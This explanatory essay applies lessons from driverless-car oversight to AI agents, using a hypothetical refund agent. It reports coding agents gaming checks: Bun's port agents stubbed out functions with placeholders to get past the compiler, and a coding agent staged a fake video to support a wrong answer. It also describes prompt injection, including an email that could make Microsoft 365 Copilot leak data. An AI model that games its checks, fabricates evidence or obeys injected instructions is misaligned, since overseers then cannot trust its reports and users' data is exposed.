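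Suppose 300 of the 1,000 daily cases are ordinary returns under $50, and a wrong refund among them costs the shop $60 instead of $150. The cost rule then allows a failure rate of 4.8% instead of 1.9%, so these cases are a good place to start. The shop should still hold the agent to 1.9%, because larger refunds come next. In the third stage, a clerk still handles refusals, because the customer bears the loss when the agent wrongly refuses a claim.

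The daily cap limits the damage if a single fault makes the agent approve every claim. Holding payments for 24 hours helps only if someone finds the fault in that time, so the auditors should choose their 50 cases from payments that haven't gone out yet.

A trigger for restoring oversight has to balance false alarms against delay. With 50 audits on each of five days, an agent that gets 1% of cases wrong will have at least seven errors by chance in about one week out of 70. If its failure rate triples, the chance of the audit finding that many is about 62% in the first week and 86% in at least one of the first two weeks. Smaller problems need smaller responses. Pan and colleagues suggest a range from extra logging, through pausing and asking a person, to isolating the agent completely.

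### Keeping approval for personal data

In the third stage, the agent can send only fixed replies without approval. The shop's software fills in the sum and sends the reply to the address on the order. A clerk still approves any message the agent writes itself, any attachment and any change to a customer's address, because nobody can take back personal data once it is sent.

The shop should keep this approval through all four stages, even after it has a program that checks outgoing messages. Suppose the agent attempts an exposure in one of every 3,650 messages, a clerk needs a minute to read a message (50 cents), and the clerk catches 70% of the exposures that the program misses. The approval then pays for itself if the program misses more than about 5% of the agent's attempts. Blocking 300 planted exposures suggests that the program misses fewer than 1%, but only if the planted exposures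 resemble the real ones. They may not, and the approval is an inexpensive way to protect against that.

### What a safety case contains

Waymo approves its releases using a safety case, an evidence-based argument that applies only to a stated use in stated conditions. California's rules require a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that the car poses no unreasonable risk. They list 14 elements for the case to cover, including the operating domain, testing, remote staff, incident response, cybersecurity and misuse. The DMV may ask outside experts to help review the case.

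The best-known standard for such arguments is UL 4600, which the American standards organization UL first published in 2020. Koopman did much of the technical work on it. UL 4600 requires developers to support each safety claim with an argument and evidence, and it lists hazards and common mistakes that they must either address or justify leaving out. An independent assessor then reviews the argument and evidence. The standard sets no pass mark or required number of test miles. It also requires *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements that show after release whether the claims still hold.

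A short safety case for the refund agent's third stage might contain these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays only ordinary returns under $50 | The payment system's rules, and test payments outside the limits, all refused | One payment outside the limits |
| Fewer than 1.9% of its payments are wrong | 1,000 audited drafts with at most 11 wrong refunds | An audit whose results rule out a rate below 1.9% |
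| It can't send personal data without approval | An inspection of its access rules, and attempted leaks, all blocked | One message that the agent wrote and no clerk approved |
| The shop can stop it and undo a day's payments | A rehearsal with real staff | A canceled payment that goes out anyway |

Pan and colleagues propose a similar document, a "reliability case". The shop's case should specify the exact version of the agent it covers, because the evidence no longer applies once the agent changes.

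A company usually writes its own safety case and wants to reach a particular conclusion, which is an obvious weakness. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. The last column of the table partly protects against this, especially if the shop pays someone outside the project to look for the disproof.

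### Levels of autonomy for agents

Several groups have proposed levels of autonomy for agents, much like the SAE levels for cars. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) bases its levels on how much control the model has over what the program does, from none to writing and running new code. *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) describes AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or agent, depending on how much of the work it leads.

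The schemes give different answers for the same refund agent:

| Scheme | A clerk approves every payment | The agent pays small refunds alone |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, by analogy (0 to 5) | About 2 | About 4 |
| Feng and colleagues (1 to 5) | 4, approver | 5, observer, for those refunds |
| Mitchell and colleagues (five levels) | Fourth, multi-step agent | Fourth, multi-step agent |
| Morris and colleagues (0 to 5) | About 4, expert | 5, agent, for those refunds |

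A vendor's claim of "Level 4 autonomy" therefore means little unless the vendor also names the scheme. Feng and colleagues' scheme is the most useful for deciding about oversight because it describes what the person does. They also argue that autonomy is a design choice separate from ability, and suggest that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. But a single level can't describe an agent that issues refunds on its own but needs approval to send messages. The shop would do better to assign a level to each kind of action.

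### Correcting faults after release

When a car company in the United States decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it has five working days to report the defect to NHTSA. For driverless cars, California requires a copy of the report on the same day. A recall of these cars usually means a software update. The state also collects reports of cars that get stuck in traffic and of hard braking on roads with limits of 35 mph or more. It collects monthly mileage too, so it can calculate how often these near misses happen per mile.

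Without closing a service, the DMV can reduce the fleet's size, service area or hours, or require a person in the car. It can also immediately suspend vehicles that have an open recall on their driving software. Waymo's two recalls of November 2026 covered 4,488 vehicles, so this power could have stopped most or all of its service in the state, but the DMV barred the cars only from freeways. To have a restriction lifted, a company must show how it fixed the problem.

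Pan and colleagues recommend that agents be managed with a practice from older engineering fields, in which staff report each failure, find its cause, fix it and check that the fix worked. The shop could do this by adding every confirmed failure to its stored test cases. The shop also needs *rollback*, the ability to return to the previous version of the agent. This may depend on the vendor keeping the old model available. Rollback stops new errors but doesn't recover money or data already lost.

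A new model should go back through the stages, though faster than the first time. The shop can run it on the stored cases, then beside the current version, then on a small share of customers. If the new version handles 5% of the 300 small refunds, a fault that affects one case in 100 will appear about once a week instead of three times a day. Starting small means rare faults take longer to find, but it prevents a common fault from reaching every customer before anyone can react. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* also recommends repeating tests at regular intervals, because an agent can get worse without an announced change.

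### Legal duties on operators

California's rules cover driverless services before, during and after their operation. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. The company's staff must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and, when asked, direct cars away from an emergency within two minutes.

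Most agents don't need a comparable permit. The refund shop could start using its agent tomorrow, although it may be liable for what the agent tells customers. If the shop operates in Europe, data protection law already requires it to report, within 72 hours of discovery, any data breach that puts people at risk.

The EU's AI Act goes further for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The measures must suit the risk and the system's degree of autonomy, so the article doesn't require people to approve every action. But for some uses of remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another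 article requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, delayed it, partly because the technical standards were late. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the date when the main duties in Article 14's chapter will apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit. The date for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I is August 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

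An ordinary refund agent would probably not count as high-risk even then. For agents that do, the vigilance experiments show a clear gap in Article 14. A company could appoint trained reviewers, warn them about automation bias and give them a stop button, and still not know what share of errors the reviewers catch.

### How staged release can mislead

An agent may do well in one stage because its cases were easy. Suppose the refund agent fails on 0.5% of ordinary cases and 10% of difficult ones. In the third stage it handles only ordinary cases, so its failure rate is 0.5%. If the shop then gives it every case, and a fifth are difficult, the rate rises to 2.4%. So the agent should start again with proposals for each new kind of case, however good its overall record is.

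The limits can also change which cases the agent receives. Once fraudsters discover that the shop pays claims under $50 without human review, they will submit more claims below that amount. The audit will show the increase, and a limit on automatic refunds per customer would make the fraud less profitable.

Commercial pressure is harder to audit. General Motors had told investors to expect $1 billion in revenue from Cruise in 2025, but that doesn't prove that money affected any safety decision. On 10 August 2023, the CPUC allowed both Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 75 days later, after the crash in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists Cruise's passenger permits as suspended too. Both companies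 had received the same CPUC approval on the same day, so that approval was weak evidence of safety.

At the shop, the pressure would probably be milder. For example, the audit might find 14 wrong refunds when only 11 are permitted, and a manager might argue that four of them resulted from unclear rules. The manager may be right. To limit this pressure, the shop should write down the failure definition and the threshold before the audit, and have someone whose budget doesn't depend on the result sign the decision.

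The shop also has to keep enough clerks to return the agent to stage 2 if necessary. Reviewing 1,000 cases a day at four minutes each takes about 67 hours, or more than eight full-time clerks. If the shop has kept only two, they can review about 240 cases a day, and the other 760 customers will have to wait. Managers who know this will be reluctant to send the agent back, even when the audit shows they should. The shop can avoid the problem by keeping more clerks on other work and giving them regular practice, or by arranging temporary staff in advance. Either option will reduce the savings from using the agent.

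## How far the comparison with self-driving cars holds

The refund shop's plan for withdrawing oversight comes largely from the history of driverless cars, but settling refunds differs from driving. Some of the differences should let an agent work alone sooner than a car could, while others make the agent harder to trust.

### Differences that favor agents

People can undo many digital actions, but not a collision. The shop, for example, can cancel a payment that it has held for 24 hours. Irreversible actions also seem to be rare, making up 0.8% of those in Anthropic's study of agents in use. But someone still has to notice a mistake in time to undo it, and Karpathy told Patel that there is almost no limit to the harm that bad software can do.

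An agent can also finish its work before any of it takes effect, so the shop can check a complete decision, reject it and have the agent try again. Nobody can check a car's whole journey in advance this way, because the car's actions take effect as it drives. The chance to check first is probably the agent's largest advantage, because a good check can make up for an unreliable agent.

Agents also have more time to respond than cars do. Patel suggested that a car's need to react at once limits the size of the model it can run, while most office work allows time for a larger one. Karpathy thought this was roughly right but expected speed to matter for office work too, once agents do it on a large scale.

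A company that wants more agents doesn't have to build vehicles, so the refund shop could double its number of agents in an afternoon and halve it again the next day. Heavy use is still expensive. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some AI researchers run up bills as high as $23,000 a day for coding agents.

Each new model makes some of the shop's evidence out of date, which limits how much rapid improvement in the models helps. The shop will often have to choose between an agent it has tested thoroughly and a better one it hasn't.

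### Differences that count against agents

Karpathy called driving one of thousands of things that people do, and thought general software engineering was in some ways much harder because it covers more ground. A company can avoid much of this difficulty by giving its agent only one job, much as Waymo began in a few sunny suburbs of Phoenix. Skorburg (2026) points out in *Will AI Harm Us?* that AI companies have done nearly the opposite, releasing agents to the public with many abilities and much less reliability. A company that uses one of these agents therefore has to set limits that the vendor hasn't set.

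Instructions to agents are also vaguer than instructions to self-driving cars. A passenger gives an address, and traffic law covers most of how the car should drive there. An agent told to "sort out this complaint" isn't told how generous to be or whether a voucher would be enough. A person would ask, but in January 2026 Karpathy complained that coding agents make wrong assumptions, build on them without checking and don't ask for clarification, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*.

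Attackers can reach an agent more easily than a car. People have stopped driverless cars by putting traffic cones on them, but someone has to walk up to each car. An attacker can reach an agent from a distance through *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material that the agent will read. This can work because a language model receives its owner's instructions and that material as one stream of text. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed that a single email could have made Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out a company's internal data without anyone clicking a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

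Attackers also make the statistics less reliable. If one wording in 1,000 tricks the refund agent, ordinary customers will rarely use it. But a fraudster who tries 3,000 wordings has a 95% chance of finding one that works, and can then use it every day.

Shared faults are a problem for cars too, but on a smaller scale. A fault in Waymo's software affects a few thousand cars that all do the same job. A fault in a popular model could affect thousands of companies on the same day, in jobs as different as refunds and payroll. The harm would depend on what each company lets its agent do. The vendor could also correct the fault for everyone at once.

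Finally, there is no shared record of agents' failures like the crash records that let American insurers compare Waymo with human drivers. Unless vendors start to pool their customers' results, each company that uses agents has to collect its own evidence of their reliability.

### How a checker makes up for an unreliable agent

Suppose an agent gets a task right with probability *s*, and a separate checker accepts every correct result and a share *b* of the wrong ones. The agent tries again after each rejection. If its attempts are independent, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

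(1 − *s*)*b* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*b*).

| Agent's success rate per attempt | Wrong results with no checker | Checker accepts 20% of wrong results | Checker accepts 1% of wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 16.7% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 20% | 4.8% | 0.25% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

An agent that is right half the time, with a checker that accepts one in 100 wrong results, is as reliable as an unchecked agent that is right 99% of the time. The checked agent needs about two attempts per task. In practice the attempts aren't fully independent, and an agent that keeps trying until something passes will eventually make a mistake that the checker can't detect.

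Two projects in 2026 show what this arrangement can achieve.

### The port of Bun to Rust

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. It was written in 535,000 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused many of its bugs. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude agents translate the whole program into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. The work took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in computing. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

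Even that might have been optimistic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that the old program usually keeps changing during a rewrite, so a nine-month estimate can turn into more than two years. Bun's rewrite took eleven days, so the old program had little time to change.

The compiler checked the code first and found about 16,000 errors, which as many as 64 agents worked through in parallel. Bun's existing tests came next. They don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the new code had to match the old program's behavior to pass. On one Linux system, about 60,000 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. Other Claude agents reviewed each change, with instructions to assume it was wrong.

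Early on, when Sumner asked the agents to get the code to compile, they got past the first checker, the compiler, by replacing some faulty functions with placeholders that did nothing. Sumner changed the instructions to stop this and confirmed that the tests were actually running before merging the new code.

Tests guarantee correct behavior only in the situations they cover. The new version of Bun passed every test but still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One arose because Rust leaves a certain kind of check out of the finished program, along with any work done inside the check. A necessary step was inside such a check, so it ran in the developers' own version but was missing from the finished program. Another fault was a placeholder value that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects reached.

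The port was a success by most measures. It fixes 128 bugs in the previous version, and Anthropic's Claude Code has used it since June. Sumner has a stake in the result because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, but Willison found signs of the unreleased version in his own copy of Claude Code. Nobody read all million added lines before the merge. Instead, Sumner supervised the process by reading samples of the code, checking that the reviewing agents caught real errors, and changing the instructions when a mistake kept recurring.

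### The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, two years after a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap in an earlier version. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents rewrote a known version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Anthropic reports that the agents took 11 days and wrote 13 million lines. According to Anthropic's technical report, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, and occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement.

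The agents made plenty of mistakes. In the first attempts, they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively, until Anthropic moved them to a platform that kept a map of what they had proved and what they still needed. These mistakes slowed the work but didn't make the result less reliable, because Lean accepts a theorem only if each step follows from earlier ones and from a few basic axioms.

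This guarantee is much stronger than the one Bun's tests provide, because it covers every possible set of numbers, not just the ones someone thought to try. But people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. That was easy for a one-line theorem, and a separate program confirmed that it matched the statement in Lean's main library. A formal statement that the refund agent follows the shop's rules would run to many pages, and a mistake in it could go unnoticed.

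The checker can also be faulty. In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports finding a bug that made Lean accept a very short, bogus proof of the same theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since written a fix. Claude's proof follows a known human argument, so the bug is no reason to doubt it. The bug would matter more if agents were searching for anything that Lean would accept.

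Lean also cannot judge whether a theorem is worth proving. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports the reaction of Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same work as Claude. He said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what this kind of checking can now do.

### Work without a checker

In both projects, people could define the right result in advance so that a program could check for it, and a failed attempt did no harm. Much office work has neither property. No program can check whether a customer's lamp really arrived broken, or whether a market report includes the right findings.

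When a program can check only part of an agent's work, the rest stays unreliable. Suppose the refund agent makes 50 mistakes a day, spread evenly over its cases, and the shop's program can check 60% of the cases and catches 99% of the mistakes in them. About 20 mistakes a day remain, nearly all in cases the program can't check. Catching every mistake in the cases it can check would prevent only about one more every three days.

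The check must also be independent of the agent. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes asking an OpenAI coding agent in 2025 to find the change that had introduced a bug. The agent named a change and produced a convincing video of the program working before it and failing afterwards. Luu then tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that the video came from an artificial setup the agent had built to show the failure. The agent's next answer was correct, and Luu still thought it had saved a lot of time, but if it had been working unattended, its wrong answer would have stood.

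A second AI model can check the work, and the reviewing agents caught real bugs in Bun. The shop would have to measure the share of wrong results the second model accepts, as it would for a clerk. Two copies of the same model may also miss the same mistakes.

The lack of a checker probably also makes agents worse at the work itself. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and a grader rewards success. Newsroom America notes that this has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can grade the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. So an agent doing unchecked work has had less useful practice at it, and nothing catches its mistakes. Rapid progress in mathematics and coding is weak evidence of equal progress on that kind of work.

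### Forecasts and their record so far

In October 2025, Karpathy predicted that agents a company could employ in place of a person or an intern were about a decade away. He said that the agents of the time "just don't work". By December, agents were writing 80% of his code, up from 20% in November. In early 2026, he said that agents had become reliable in December, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. His example was an agent that built a video analysis dashboard in 30 minutes, a job that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

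The Decoder called this a dramatic reversal. His view of coding agents did reverse, but that doesn't settle the forecast, because in January he also advised people to watch agents "like a hawk" when the code matters. He had found agents to be excellent assistants, but not employees who could work alone.

| Date | Forecast | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Karpathy: about a decade until agents can replace an employee or intern | Undecided |
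| Autumn 2025 | OpenAI: an automated "research intern" by September 2026 | Achieved by OpenAI's own measurements |
| January 2026 | Cotra: a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 | Too low: about a working week |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Undecided |

Within two months of making her forecast, Cotra considered it much too conservative. Car companies' forecasts were all too optimistic, but they were predicting a service with no driver, while Cotra was predicting the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. OpenAI defines its research intern as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, its agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Both forecasts in the table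 that have come due were therefore about what agents can do, and they are not evidence of how well people can predict when agents will work unsupervised.

Forecasters remain very uncertain about when AI systems will be capable of all remote work. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* in November that such systems might arrive within a year if current trends continue, but also might not.

### Equal effort per nine, or a growing time horizon

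Like Karpathy, Gorman (2026) argues in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* that each nine of reliability is as hard to reach as the last, and he applies this to coding agents. He thinks that beyond some point, preventing another error costs more than it saves, and he suspects that a person is still checking the work at that point.

However, if each nine takes equal effort, four nines would take four times the work of one, which doesn't by itself put high reliability out of reach. Gorman's economic argument is better, because each nine prevents only a tenth as many failures as the one before. But his conclusion depends on how much a failure and a checker cost. With a cheap automatic check, a company may be able to afford several more nines without a person checking.

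However, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* argues that time horizons also grow exponentially at 80% success, so the trend holds even for people who need more reliability. If an agent is equally likely to fail at any point in a task, then at METR's latest doubling time its reliability on tasks of a fixed length would improve by about one nine a year, for example from 90% to 99%.

The two arguments are compatible because each additional nine of reliability can take the same amount of work while developers do that work faster every year. The disagreement is about how quickly the failure rate falls on real tasks of a fixed length, at the high success rates that unsupervised work requires.

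The evidence on this is poor. The trend in METR's horizons is fairly solid for benchmark tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks. If it had, the doubling time could be different. For real work, the rough fit to OpenAI's figures supported Naam's claim that the horizon at 80% success is growing slowly, since it rose only from 13 to 16 minutes in seven months. At that pace the horizon would double in about two years, and adding a nine of reliability would take six or seven years instead of one, but these figures are among the least reliable in the dispute.

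The refund shop could measure how fast agents are improving at its own work. Suppose it keeps 10,000 old cases with carefully checked answers, and today's agent gets 100 of them wrong. If adding a nine of reliability takes one year, next year's agent will get about 10 wrong. If it takes six and a half years, next year's agent will get about 70 wrong. That difference is large enough that chance alone is unlikely to hide it.

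### Which lessons carry over

Several lessons from self-driving cars also apply to agents, despite the differences. A good record under supervision doesn't show how well a system will work alone, and success in one operating domain doesn't establish success in another. The second lesson matters more for agents, because a new task can differ from the last one far more than one street differs from another.

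The comparison also holds for hidden human help. Driverless taxis have remote staff, and a company that says its agents work alone may have engineers who restart them, clerks who answer their questions and a person like Sumner who notices when they cheat. Anyone who copies the agent without those people will probably get worse results.

Other lessons apply mainly to cars. Waymo had to put the public at some risk to learn its real rate of serious crashes, while the shop can test its agent without harming customers. Injury crashes per million miles works as a measure because driving is a single job with a long record of human performance. No equivalent figure could describe an agent that handles refunds at one company and edits databases at another.

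The time self-driving cars took is also a poor guide to how long agents will take. Car companies spent much of it on sensors, maps, vehicles and permits, none of which the shop needs. The shop could let its agent pay small refunds after a few months of trials, because mistakes would cost little and it could reverse most of them. An agent that gives medical advice doesn't need sensors either, but its mistakes can be fatal and hard to detect, so the car industry's schedule is no basis for predicting when it will be ready.
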